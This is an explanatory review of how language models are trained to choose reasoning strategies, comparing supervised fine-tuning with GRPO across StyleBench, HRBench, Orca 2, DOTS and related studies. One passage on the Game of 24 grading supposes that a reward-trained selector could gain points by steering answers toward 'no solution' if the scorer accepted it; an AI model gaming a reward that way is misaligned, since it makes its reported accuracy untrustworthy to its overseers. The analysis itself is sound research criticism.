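# Teaching language models to choose a reasoning strategy by supervised fine-tuning: memorised patterns or transferable choice

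## What it means for a model to choose how to reason

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can reach an answer in several ways. It can print the answer immediately, write out intermediate steps first, try several approaches and abandon those that fail, or write a short program and run it. Researchers call these reasoning strategies, though some papers use "style", "format" or "mode". At first, a person chose the strategy through the wording of the prompt. More recently, researchers have tried to have the model choose. The obvious method is supervised fine-tuning, in which researchers collect problems, label each with the strategy that suits it, and train the model to reproduce the labels. What a model learns from this is unsettled. It may learn something about problems that would carry over to new ones, or it may only pick up the patterns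 and proportions of its training set. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from small and medium-sized open models.

### One puzzle, three ways

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each number once, to make 24. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) compares three prompts on the numbers 11, 10, 5 and 1. Asked for the answer directly, the model gave (11 − 1) × (10 − 5), which is 50. Working step by step, it computed 11 − 10 = 1, 1 × 1 = 1 and 5 × 1 = 5, which left no numbers to combine, and then gave a final expression that uses the 1 twice and equals 4. The third prompt contained examples of search, including failed branches. With this prompt, the model started with 11 − 1, failed to reach 24, and backtracked to try other first steps. The fifth, 11 + 1 = 12, led to 12 × 10 = 120 and 120 ÷ 5 = 24.

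The same paper gives GPT-4's success rates on a hundred fairly hard puzzles of this kind and on a hundred questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GPT-4 is long superseded, so the gaps between the rows matter more than the rates themselves.

| Strategy | Game of 24 | Model calls per puzzle | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | 1 | 51% |
| Step by step | 4.0% | 1 | 86% |
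| Tree search run by an outside program | 69% | about 109 | 90% |
| Search written out in one reply | 71% | 1 | 89% |

Writing out steps raises the score by 35 points on school maths but lowers it on the puzzle. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) explains the lower puzzle score: around 60% of GPT-4's step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first equation, and a single chain of steps cannot go back and try another. On school maths, search adds three or four points over writing out steps, which is a small gain if it takes a hundred calls.

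Whether search helps also depends on the model, which must be able to carry it out. With the same search prompt, GPT-4 solved 71% of the puzzles, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, solved 3%, no more than it solved step by step.

### The strategies

In *chain of thought*, a model writes a single run of steps and then the answer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this helps. The expression (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x, evaluated at x = π, simplifies to 1, yet GPT-4o and Claude failed every time they answered immediately. A few lines of written algebra cancel the factors and make the problem easy. The usual explanation is that a network does a limited amount of computation per token, so writing more tokens before the answer allows more computation on it.

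*Chain of draft* keeps the reasoning steps but shortens each one. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, asked models to use at most five words per step. For a problem in which Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some away and has 12 left, the whole draft is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". On GSM8K, this cut GPT-4o's output from 205 tokens per answer to 44 and its accuracy from 95.4% to 91.1%. Small models lost more accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, dropped from 59.1% to 43.1%.

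*Sketch-of-Thought* (Aytes, Baek and Hwang, 2025) has a model reason in one of three shorthands instead of full sentences: linked concepts (Seoul → South Korea → won), bare equations, or a specialist's abbreviations. A small separate network reads the question and picks the shorthand, so it is already a trained strategy selector. It learned from 14,200 questions that GPT-4o had sorted using written definitions of the shorthands. Its labels therefore record which shorthand GPT-4o judged suitable, and nobody had checked which one worked.

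In *tree of thoughts*, an ordinary program runs a search using the model. For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues' program prompts the model to propose possible next equations, then to rate each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It keeps the best five positions and repeats until three equations are in place. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this sort of controlling program a harness. In *algorithm of thoughts*, the method of Sel and colleagues, the whole search takes place in a single reply. The prompt shows worked searches, and the model writes out its own, including first steps, dead ends and returns to earlier steps.

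*StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five strategies across 15 open models. Two of them are called tree of thoughts and algorithm of thoughts, but the sample prompt for the first asks the model to imagine three experts talking a problem through, and the prompt for the second asks for a forward analysis followed by a backward check. Neither prompt includes an outside program or worked examples of backtracking. The benchmark's chain of draft prompt also differs from the original, since it asks for a draft and then a refinement, with no five-word limit. A poor score for "tree of thoughts" in this benchmark is therefore weak evidence against the 2023 method.

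A model can also hand part of the work to a tool, most often by writing code. In *Chain of Mindset* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026), the model writes Python, a machine runs it, and any error message goes back to the model for up to two repairs. The arithmetic is then exact, but the model still has to set up the right calculation.

Finally, a model can choose how much to think. Training makes reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a *long chain of thought*, an extended trace that includes checking, backtracking and changes of approach. For these models, the choice is often just whether to think at length, briefly or not at all.

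### Why not always think hard?

Choosing how to reason matters partly because long reasoning costs money and time, even on easy questions. The survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025) reports a March 2025 test in which DeepSeek-R1 took 42 seconds to decide whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, took 19. Researchers call this overthinking, and it is the most common complaint about models that reason the same way on everything.

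The length of reasoning also affects accuracy. *Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a range of models on ten reasoning tasks and found that performance peaks at a certain length, after which more reasoning does harm. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best length rose steadily with difficulty for three small Qwen models, and the theory in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts that it falls as models get more capable, so no single length is best for every task and model.

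*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers by the same model to the same question. On maths benchmarks, taking the answer with the shortest reasoning chain beat taking one at random by 2 to 16 points on average. This suggests that length is a poor measure of quality. It doesn't show that cutting a chain short would help, since a model probably also writes more when it is failing to find a solution.

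Format has similar effects. Averaged over seven models, sketch of thought cut output from 228 tokens to 60 and lowered accuracy by one point. But with Qwen2.5-32B it raised maths scores from 84.2% to 86.9% and lowered medical scores from 67.7% to 61.1%, so someone who could tell those questions apart in advance would use it only for maths. Models do not reliably make this sort of adjustment on their own. According to *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), they reason for longer when easy questions become slightly harder, but do not do so consistently across all levels of difficulty.

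### Selection and execution

Guo and colleagues write the problem down in a form that is useful for everything that follows:

p(y | x) = Σₛ π(s | x) · p(y | x, s)

Here x is the problem, y is an answer and s is one strategy from a fixed list. *Strategy selection*, π(s | x), is the probability that the model picks strategy s for problem x. *Execution*, p(y | x, s), is the probability that it reaches answer y when it uses strategy s on x. Multiplying the two for each strategy and summing over the list (Σₛ) gives p(y | x), the overall probability of answer y. The *selector* is the part of the system that supplies π. It may be a separate network or the same model naming a strategy before it starts on the problem.

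GPT-4's puzzle scores show how accuracy depends on both choosing a strategy and carrying it out. A selector that chose at random, with equal probability, between answering directly (7.3% solved) and writing out a search (71%) would solve about 39% of puzzles. Always choosing search would raise that to 71% without the model getting any better at arithmetic. Improving search to 90% but still choosing at random would give only 49%.

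On a test made up entirely of such puzzles, though, a model doesn't need a selector, because "always search" is a good rule. A selector has to beat the *best fixed strategy*, the one that scores highest when a model uses it on every problem. The upper limit is the score of an *oracle*, a hypothetical selector that always picks the strategy most likely to succeed. A selector can be useful only if the oracle scores higher than the best fixed strategy, and Guo and colleagues did find that no single strategy was best on every task.

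*Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes prompts that make one model solve logic problems in any of four ways, without fine-tuning. A model that can use all four strategies may still be unable to choose the right one for a given problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on the same distinction between having strategies and choosing among them. Its strategies are finer-grained, such as exhaustive search and analytic reduction, and an observer has to identify them from the finished text because the model never names them.

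The formula has the model choose a strategy once, at the start, and keep it, which leaves out switching partway through a problem. People do this, and Jiang and colleagues built a system that can too. At each step, it chooses based on the problem and everything tried so far. When asked how long the Sun's arms would be if the Sun were a head, the system drew a figure to get the proportions, then reasoned about whether "head size" meant radius or diameter, then ran code for the multiplication. *Meta-level control* is the general term for how a model steers its own reasoning, which includes choosing a strategy, monitoring how it is going and changing it. Strategy selection, as the formula defines it, is the simplest part of meta-level control and the easiest to test.

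### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate examples. The trainer supplies pairs of a prompt and a desired output, and adjusts the model to make those outputs more probable. Training minimises cross-entropy loss, which at each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the example. The loss is about 0.1 for a token the model gave 90% probability, and 4.6 for one it gave 1%. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, state the goal as maximising the sum of log π(y | x) over all the examples, where π here stands for the whole model and y for a whole response. If the desired output is just a strategy label, written s*(x), the loss for that problem is −log π(s*(x) | x). This loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the label, not on whether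 the model then gets the problem right.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) has the model produce its own outputs and makes the rewarded ones more likely. With outcome rewards, the reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model reached it. The most common RL method in this literature is *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), which samples several outputs for each problem and compares each output's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above average and become more likely, while the wrong ones score 0.25 below and become less likely. If both right attempts used search, the model becomes more likely to use search on that problem, without anyone having to label search as the strategy to use. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight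 fail, every reward equals the average, so the rewards don't make any attempt more or less likely.

### Memorised choices and transferable ones

Suppose a trainer labels every number puzzle "search" and every word problem "chain of thought", and the fine-tuned model then labels new problems from the same source perfectly. The model could have memorised which label goes with each type of problem, or it could have learned to choose a strategy in a way that transfers to other types.

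The choice is *memorised* if it follows the training examples, their proportions or their surface cues. A surface cue is a feature of wording or format, such as four bare numbers in a row, that accompanies a strategy in the training data but isn't the reason the strategy works. The choice *transfers* if it stays good on kinds of problem that were absent from training. A model that memorised and a model whose choice transfers would score the same on the trainer's own test set, but they would behave differently once the problems changed. For example, a model asked to make 24 from 6, 4, 1 and 1 can answer directly, because the product of the numbers is 24, but a model that had learned to search whenever it sees four bare numbers would still search. Similarly, a model that had memorised surface cues would use a straight chain of thought on a seating puzzle that needs trial and error, because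 the puzzle is in plain English and looks like a word problem. If 70% of the training labels were "chain of thought", a model that had learned mainly the proportions would still choose it about 70% of the time on a test where it suits hardly any problems. In the extreme case, called *collapse*, the model picks one strategy for nearly every problem.

Examples can teach a model to carry out a reasoning strategy. Sel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 900 examples for the Game of 24. Its success rate rose from 3% to 12% when the examples were step-by-step solutions, and from 3% to 63% when they were written-out searches. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026), a theoretical paper comparing SFT with reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards (RLVR), suggests a likely reason for the gap. In its simplified model, SFT changes behaviour only in situations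 that appear in the examples, and clean step-by-step solutions contain no dead ends.

A harder question is whether examples can also teach a model to select a strategy. The 63% result on one kind of puzzle doesn't test this, because every training example used the same strategy. Examples of selection also give the model much less to imitate. A written-out search for one puzzle runs to hundreds of tokens, each showing the model what to do next, whereas a strategy label is a word or two and doesn't explain the choice.

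## A selector trained on 3,000 labelled problems

In *StyleBench*, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on strategy labels and concluded that it had learned only a shallow preference for certain strategies. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, contains the label counts and training settings. The revised version adds accuracy scores and a second selector, trained with reinforcement learning, that did much better.

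The fine-tuned selector was about as accurate as always using chain of draft, so the training did not improve on that simple rule. But the labels favoured short answers over reliable ones, and even a perfect choice of strategy for each dataset would have raised accuracy by only about a point. The selector was also not tested on any kind of problem missing from its training data.

### How a problem got its label

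For each problem, Guo and colleagues ran all five strategies: chain of thought, chain of draft, sketch of thought, tree of thought and algorithm of thought. They then labelled the problem with the strategy that produced the shortest correct answer.

On one problem in the revised version's appendix, two strategies missed the correct answer by only one. The problem comes from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and asks how many divisors of n² are smaller than n but do not divide n, where n = 2³¹ × 3¹⁹. The answer is 589. Qwen-7B got 589 with chain of thought and chain of draft, 588 with tree of thought and algorithm of thought, and 909 with sketch of thought. Under the rule, the label would go to whichever of the two correct strategies gave the shorter reply.

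Some problems get no label. On a Game of 24 puzzle with the numbers 2, 2, 7 and 10, Qwen-7B fell into a loop with every strategy and never gave a final answer, so there was no correct reply to choose.

Guo and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 problems for three epochs, or passes through the data. They tried both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights, and LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Given a new problem, the trained model names a strategy, then answers using the prompt for that strategy.

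It is unclear whether the training examples included reasons for choosing a strategy. In the main text of the first version, Guo and colleagues mention "explicit rationales", but the training example in their appendix contains only a problem and the name of a strategy. If all the examples looked like that, the experiment tested whether a model can work out the reasons for a choice from the choices alone. It would not have tested training on explained choices, which might give different results.

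### Why short strategies collect the labels

The labelling rule can give most of the labels to the less accurate of two strategies, even though it never picks a wrong answer or a needlessly long one.

In a hypothetical example, strategy B always produces less text than strategy A. On one type of problem, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%. Each strategy is tried once, and their results are independent.

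- B is right on 50% of the problems and gets the label for all of them, whether or not A is right too.
- A gets the label only when A is right and B is wrong, which happens on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the problems.
- Both fail on the other 20%, which get no label.

So 80% of the problems have a label, and 62.5% of those labels (50/80) are B. A selector that learns to answer "B" for this type of problem will solve 50% of them, while answering "A" would solve 60%.

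If A succeeds with probability a and B with probability b, B gets more labels than A whenever b > a/(1 + a). For a = 0.6 the threshold is 0.375, so B could fail on six problems out of ten and still get most of the labels. Even if A never failed, a shorter strategy would get most of the labels if it was right slightly more than half the time.

The rule does no harm if the selector can tell in advance which problems B will solve. It would then use B on those and A on the rest, solving 80% of all the problems with as few tokens as possible. The rule does harm when B's success can't be predicted from the problem, because the label then records only which attempt happened to work.

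Labels based on a single result per model can be unreliable. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, studied the closely related task of choosing which of six models should answer a question. They reworded each of 200 questions per dataset in five ways and ran every model five times on each wording, giving 25 results per model for each question. When they drew different single results from these 25, the model that looked best changed on 97% of graduate-level science questions and 64.5% of maths problems. On a reading comprehension dataset, the label from a single result disagreed with the label from all 25 on 47% of questions.

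Lai and colleagues trained 100 selectors that differed only in the draw of single results used for training, and the selectors' test scores also varied. Labels based on all 25 results, with a penalty for models whose results were erratic, improved the outcome in 40 of 42 comparisons, mostly by a few hundredths on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

Guo and colleagues removed one source of chance by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model give the same reply each time it gets the same prompt. But the wording of the problem can still change the result, and a strategy that gives an answer off by one with one wording may give the right answer with another.

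With five strategies, the advantage of being short gets much larger. Suppose each strategy succeeds on half the problems, independently of the others, and the five always rank in the same order by length. The shortest gets the label on 50% of problems, the next on 25%, then 12.5%, 6.25% and about 3%. Of all the labels, the shortest gets 51.6% and the longest 3.2%, although the two are equally good.

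In the actual training data, chain of draft had 58.28% of the labels, about thirteen times tree of thought's 4.49%. Their accuracies are much closer, averaging 54.0% for chain of draft and 47.8% for tree of thought in the revised version's tests on Qwen-7B-Instruct. Length probably explains much of the remaining gap in labels. On one question that both strategies answered correctly, tree of thought wrote 1,912 characters and chain of draft 1,005. The invented case can't reproduce the true shares exactly, because real strategies are not independent and their order of length varies, but it does show that a lopsided set of labels is weak evidence of which strategies work.

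### What the selector chose

Guo and colleagues then had the trained selector choose strategies for 300 questions.

| Strategy | Share of training labels | Share of choices | Questions out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of draft | 58.28% | 80.67% | 242 |
| Tree of thought | 4.49% | 14.67% | 44 |
| The other three together | 37.2% | 4.7% | 14 |

A passage in the first version's appendix describes the labels as balanced, but these shares contradict that. The training loss favours common labels when a model is unsure, so some bias towards chain of draft is unsurprising.

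In the first version, Guo and colleagues call the selector's bias "pathological", but they also write that the model had learned when tree of thought helps. The counts give some support to both descriptions. Three strategies that together had more than a third of the labels almost vanished from the selector's choices, which looks like the early stages of collapse. But the selector chose tree of thought for 44 of the 300 questions. Copying the label proportions would have produced about 13 such choices, and always giving the most common label would have produced none, so something about those 44 questions must have prompted the choice.

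The selector may have responded to a real sign that tree of thought would work, or to a surface cue such as the layout of a number puzzle. The 300 questions may also have contained more of the kind of problem labelled tree of thought, and Guo and colleagues do not say where the questions came from. They could have checked by also answering the 44 questions with chain of draft and comparing the results, but they report no such comparison.

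They also define selection accuracy as the share of problems on which the selector picks the labelled strategy, but give no value for it in the text. Any value would need to be compared with the 58% that a selector would score by always answering "chain of draft" on questions with the same mix of labels as the training data.

### How much there was to gain

The revised version has no new label counts, but it reports answer accuracy. Guo and colleagues tested the five fixed strategies and the two trained selectors on AIME, GSM8K, the Game of 24 and two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and LogiQA (logic). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

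| Method | AIME | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Game of 24 | LogiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.4 | 76.4 | 92.4 | 17.6 | 40.0 | 50.2 |
| Chain of draft | 25.6 | 81.2 | 92.8 | 22.8 | 47.8 | 54.0 |
| Sketch of thought | 23.4 | 73.0 | 89.8 | 24.4 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| Tree of thought | 23.2 | 75.2 | 91.6 | 16.4 | 32.8 | 47.8 |
| Algorithm of thought | 23.4 | 79.8 | 92.0 | 15.4 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
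| SFT selector | 24.6 | 79.4 | 92.6 | 21.6 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| GRPO selector | 27.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 | 34.4 | 54.2 | 58.8 |

The best fixed strategy is chain of draft, at 54.0%. The SFT selector averages 53.3%, so on this measure the training was worth nothing.

However, choosing the best strategy for each dataset could improve the average only slightly. If a selector always recognised which dataset a question came from and used the best of the five strategies for it, it would use chain of draft for AIME, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, and sketch of thought for the Game of 24 and LogiQA. Its average would be (25.6 + 81.2 + 92.8 + 24.4 + 51.8)/5, or about 55.2%, only 1.1 points better than always using chain of draft.

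Using chain of draft four times out of five is reasonable, because it is the best strategy on three datasets and within four points of the best on the other two. The selector's clearer mistake was choosing sketch of thought too rarely, for at most 14 of the 300 questions. Tree of thought is less accurate than chain of draft on all five datasets, so the selector also used it too often, unless it was very good at picking out the individual problems where tree of thought works better.

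The 55.2% is the highest score possible when a single strategy is chosen for each dataset. Strategies fail on different problems even within a dataset, so always choosing the best strategy for each problem would score higher, perhaps much higher. Guo and colleagues do not report how often at least one strategy succeeded, so we don't know how much higher.

The table has no error bars. All 25 scores for fixed strategies are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 questions per dataset. If so, the standard error of each average is about 0.8 points, and the 0.7-point gap between the SFT selector and chain of draft is within sampling error. The GRPO selector's lead is too large to attribute to sampling error. Two of the selectors' scores, 48.5 and 94.5, are impossible on 500 questions, so they may come from a different set of questions or an average of several runs.

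A rough calculation suggests that the SFT selector adapted little to the problem. A selector that picked strategies at random, in the proportions from the 300 questions (80.67% chain of draft, 14.67% tree of thought and the remainder split evenly), would average 53.0% given the accuracies in the table. The real one averaged 53.3%. The two differ by less than a percentage point on four of the datasets. On LogiQA the real selector scores 48.5% and the random one would score about 45%, possibly because the real one had learned to avoid tree of thought there. That is weak evidence of some useful learning. The calculation assumes that the selector in the revised version chose in the same proportions as the one in the first.

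The 53.3% also may not mean that the selector failed to learn, because its training labels favoured the shortest strategy that works, while the table measures only accuracy. A selector could follow its labels well and use far fewer tokens, and the table would not show the reduction.

### Why the GRPO selector did better

The GRPO selector averages 58.8%, 5.5 points higher than the SFT selector and 3.7 points higher than choosing the best strategy for each dataset. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that a model learns to choose better from the results of its own attempts than from labels. They may be right, but the two selectors also differed in ways other than how they learned.

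The GRPO selector's reward for each attempt was:

r = accuracy − λ · cost + γ · bonus

Accuracy depends on whether the answer is right, and cost is the number of tokens. The bonus is 1 if the answer is right and the strategy is not one of the five on the list, and 0 otherwise. λ and γ weight the cost and the bonus. This selector could invent strategies, whereas the SFT selector could only choose from the list. A correct answer under an invented strategy name earned more than an equally long correct answer under a listed one.

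In one example from Guo and colleagues, the model has to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. It proposes a "Pair-and-Target Search", combining two numbers into a useful value and checking whether the remaining numbers can then reach the target. It divides 8 by 8 to get 1, subtracts that from 7 to get 6, and multiplies by 4. They contrast this with the SFT selector, which chose chain of thought for a word problem about packs of notebooks and pens and solved it correctly. But the problems are different and both selectors succeeded, so the examples don't show that either one chooses better.

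More than half of the GRPO selector's margin over the best fixed strategy for each dataset comes from the Game of 24, where it scores 34.4% against 24.4%. On each of the other four datasets, it leads by 1.7 to 2.4 points. The selector also invents strategies most often on the Game of 24, in about 12% of attempts, compared with under 3% on the other datasets.

Invented strategies probably don't explain the selector's whole lead on the puzzles. If the 12% rate of invented strategies holds for the test puzzles and every one of those attempts succeeded, the selector would still have had to solve 25.5% of the remaining puzzles to reach 34.4% overall. That 25.5% is slightly higher than the best fixed strategy's score. If only half of the invented strategies worked, the selector would have had to solve 32% of the rest.

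The GRPO-trained model may have chosen well among the five strategies from puzzle to puzzle, or it may have become better at solving the puzzles. In the revised version's formulas, the selector and the solver are separate, and training applies to the selector. But in the Pair-and-Target example, as described, the GRPO-trained model both proposes the strategy and uses it to solve the puzzle. If the trained model also wrote the answers, the 58.8% combines the effects of better selection and better solving, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

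The marking of the puzzles may also be unreliable. In the appendix's case study of the numbers 2, 2, 7 and 10, Guo and colleagues count "no solution" as correct when a small Qwen model gives it, yet the same case study includes a larger model's solution, (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2 = 24. The program that scored the full test may have been stricter. If it was not, a selector that learned from rewards could have gained points by choosing strategies that led the model to answer "no solution".

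Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *HRBench*, a better-controlled comparison of SFT and GRPO. They trained selectors for Qwen3.5-9B, which can think at length, think within a token limit or answer without thinking. They used almost the same labelling rule, choosing the mode that gave correct answers with the fewest tokens, but based each label on several attempts per mode. During GRPO they froze the model that solved the problems, so that only the selector could change, and gave no bonus for inventing anything.

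The SFT selector averaged 54.5% over five datasets of maths, science and programming problems, and the GRPO selector averaged 54.6%. (I calculated these averages from the dataset scores, because the paper's own are ten points lower for every method, apparently by mistake.) The GRPO selector used about 5,000 tokens per problem, compared with 9,900 for the SFT selector. Its reward gave extra credit for short correct answers, which helps to explain the difference.

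Ning and colleagues' result means that replacing labels with rewards doesn't by itself bring a five-point gain in accuracy, and it gives more reason to suspect that the other differences between the two *StyleBench* selectors matter. It doesn't refute the *StyleBench* result, because choosing how long to think is different from choosing among five strategies.

### Tests on other problems

Guo and colleagues do not test transfer. They compare the selectors on the same five tasks they used for the fixed strategies, and they describe no split that kept the test questions out of training. The SFT selector's low score therefore reflects a failure to learn a useful choice even on familiar tasks, rather than a failure to transfer one. The GRPO selector's high score is also not evidence that its choices would transfer.

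Ning and colleagues come closer to testing transfer, because they trained only on maths and also tested on science and programming. Their SFT selector beat the best fixed mode, never thinking, by about two points on average. That lead depends on AIME, where the selector solved 22 of 30 problems and the model without thinking solved 16. On the other four datasets the selector averaged 49.8%, against 52.1% for never thinking, and it lost on both sets of programming problems. An untrained version, which asked the model to judge each problem's difficulty, scored almost the same as the trained selector on programming. So training on maths made the selector use less computation on programming problems but taught it little about when thinking would help there.

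Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) included some of the missing checks in *Think Less, Code Better*, a study of programming. Their selector is a small network that chooses among 12 short instructions, such as "Think step by step" and "Keep it simple". It uses a coding model's internal activity at an early layer to predict which instructions would lead to a working program. They trained it on half the problems and tested it on the other half. For each problem, the labels recorded every instruction that led to a working program, regardless of the program's length, so they were not biased towards short answers.

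The selector still did not beat the best fixed instruction in any of eight tests across four small models and two sets of problems. The difference was not statistically significant in seven tests, and in the eighth the selector was clearly worse, at 44% against 50%. This makes the shortest-correct rule less likely to be the only cause of the *StyleBench* result.

The selector of Ghoshal and colleagues also had room to improve. With the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, it solved 54% of the test problems, while the best fixed instruction solved 56%. But 78% of the problems were solved by at least one of the 12 instructions. Some of that gap is luck, since 12 attempts will solve more problems than one even if the instructions make no real difference.

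## Where the strategy labels come from

A strategy label is a claim about a solver as well as about a problem. Take 4,817 × 3,926. A model that makes slips in long multiplication should write a line of code, while a model that multiplies reliably has no need to. The right label therefore depends on both the problem x and the model m that has to solve it:

s*(x, m) = the strategy s with which m is most likely to answer x correctly

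Real models differ in which strategy works better for them. In *DOTS*, Yue, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested two models on the competition problems in the MATH dataset. GPT-4o-mini solved 70.2% of them step by step and 67.2% with code, while Llama-3-70B solved 50.4% step by step and 54.7% with code. A trainer who had to give the whole dataset one label would choose "step by step" for GPT-4o-mini and "code" for Llama-3-70B. *To Code or not to Code?* (2025) argues more generally that a model's use of tools should depend on the limits of its own abilities, and that fine-tuning on fixed templates does not take those limits into account.

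Researchers have chosen strategy labels based on the type of problem, the output of a stronger model, or the results of the model being trained. Some have avoided choosing a strategy for each problem by showing the model every problem solved with every strategy.

### Sorting problems by type

Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Orca 2*, set out to teach small models when to use a strategy as well as how. They argued that copying a stronger model's behaviour could be a mistake, because GPT-4 can immediately answer some questions that a small model has to work through.

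They grouped 1,448 tasks by hand into 126 sub-categories so that all the tasks in a sub-category could share one detailed instruction. In one example, the model must put five shuffled sentences into story order. GPT-4 got the order wrong with no special instruction, when asked to reason step by step, and when asked to explain its answer. It got the order right when instructed to find the theme, then the causes and effects, then the opening sentence.

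GPT-4 wrote its answers under these detailed instructions. Before training the small model, Mitra and colleagues replaced each instruction with a generic one about being careful and helpful, a step they call prompt erasing. The training data therefore paired each task with a well-organised answer but omitted the original instruction, so the small model had to learn to take that approach unprompted. The method produced about 817,000 examples, which they used with older data to fine-tune LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used an earlier Orca model's performance to help fit the strategies to the student, but only for whole types of task.

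The 13-billion-parameter Orca 2 model solved 59% of GSM8K, compared with 25% for LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, which has the same base model. That gap can't be attributed to strategy selection, because the two models had different fine-tuning data, and Orca 2's included GSM8K training problems. More direct evidence about selection comes from adding the generic instruction at test time. This raised the model's score on DROP, a set of reading questions that need counting or arithmetic, from 58.0% to 70.9%, but lowered its score on RACE, a school reading exam, from 82.9% to 79.2%. The instruction names no strategy, but it accompanied the training examples, so some of what the model learned about approaching a task probably depended on that wording.

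*Omni-AutoThink* (2025) describes an even coarser way of labelling by type. Its first and largest training set labels an example "thinking" if the source data included a reasoning trace and "no thinking" otherwise, because sorting so many problems by difficulty would have been impractical. These labels mostly reflect how the source datasets were built. To correct for this, the model then trains on a second set with more precise labels.

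### Asking a stronger model

The selector for sketch-of-thought learned from questions that GPT-4o had sorted. In *Mixture of Reasonings*, Xiong, Fan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write the strategies as well as choose among them. It produced sets of 50, 150, 300 and 500 templates, each a general outline for solving a problem. For each training problem, GPT-4o selected one of five randomly drawn templates as the most useful. A model solved the problem with that template, and the researchers kept the solution if the answer was right. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the problems and solutions without the templates, much as Mitra and colleagues had left out their instructions.

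Each solution kept by this process used a template that worked once. Nobody tried the other four templates, so the data contain no evidence that GPT-4o's choice was better.

The training and test problems came from the same five datasets: HotpotQA and StrategyQA (questions that require combining several facts), MMLU (exam questions), BigToM (stories about what characters believe) and a creative writing task. The table gives the average score for a prompt containing only the question and for one that adds "Let's think step by step".

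| Fine-tuning | Question only | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0.708 |
| 50 templates | 0.649 | 0.585 |
| 150 templates | 0.700 | 0.730 |
| 300 templates | 0.689 | 0.715 |
| 500 templates | 0.734 | 0.707 |

Xiong and colleagues emphasise two scores, 0.730 and 0.734, which are respectively 2.2 and 13.5 points above the untrained model's score with the same prompt. In the abstract, they attribute both to the 150-template model, but the second belongs to the 500-template model. The 13.5-point gain shrinks to 2.6 points against a fairer baseline, the untrained model prompted to reason, which scores 0.708.

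StrategyQA accounts for 10.4 of the 13.5 points. The untrained model scored 0.400 there when asked only the question, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, and 0.940 when asked to think step by step. Fine-tuning raised the first score to 0.920, so the model learned to reason by default as it already did when the prompt included that instruction.

The 2.2-point gain is about the size of the sampling error, since each dataset supplied only 50 test questions, or 80 for BigToM. When Xiong and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 200 questions per dataset, the gain grew to 4.1 points (0.723 against 0.682). BigToM alone contributes 3.6 of those points, so the gain looks like a real improvement on one kind of question that was in the training data.

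The design can't show whether the model got better at choosing a strategy or at carrying one out. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to BigToM stories should improve a model's performance on BigToM whichever template produced the solutions. To isolate the effect of template choice, Xiong and colleagues would have needed a second model trained on the same problems with templates picked at random. They also don't report which template the trained model follows on each problem, so it may be using much the same approach throughout.

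### Counting the solver's own successes

Yue and colleagues took the solver into account by trying every strategy on it. In their method, DOTS, a strategy is a path with up to three stages. The model may first rewrite the question or break it into parts. It then solves the problem in words or with code. Finally, it may check its answer and try again if the check fails. Because the first and last stages can be skipped, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 paths.

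For each training problem, the solver runs every path four times, then runs the eight most successful paths four more times each. The path with the best overall success rate becomes the label, and ties go to the shorter path. Yue and colleagues drop problems that all paths solve or that none solve. GPT-4o then writes a short explanation of why the winning path suits the problem. This process produced 1,722 training examples for GPT-4o-mini and 1,624 for Llama-3-70B.

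A separate, smaller model, Llama-3-8B, learned to read a problem and produce the explanation and then the path. The solver's weights did not change, so any improvement has to come from the choice of path, although the chosen path can still use more computation than a simpler strategy would. *Mixture of Reasonings* does not keep the solver fixed in this way, so its improvements could have other causes.

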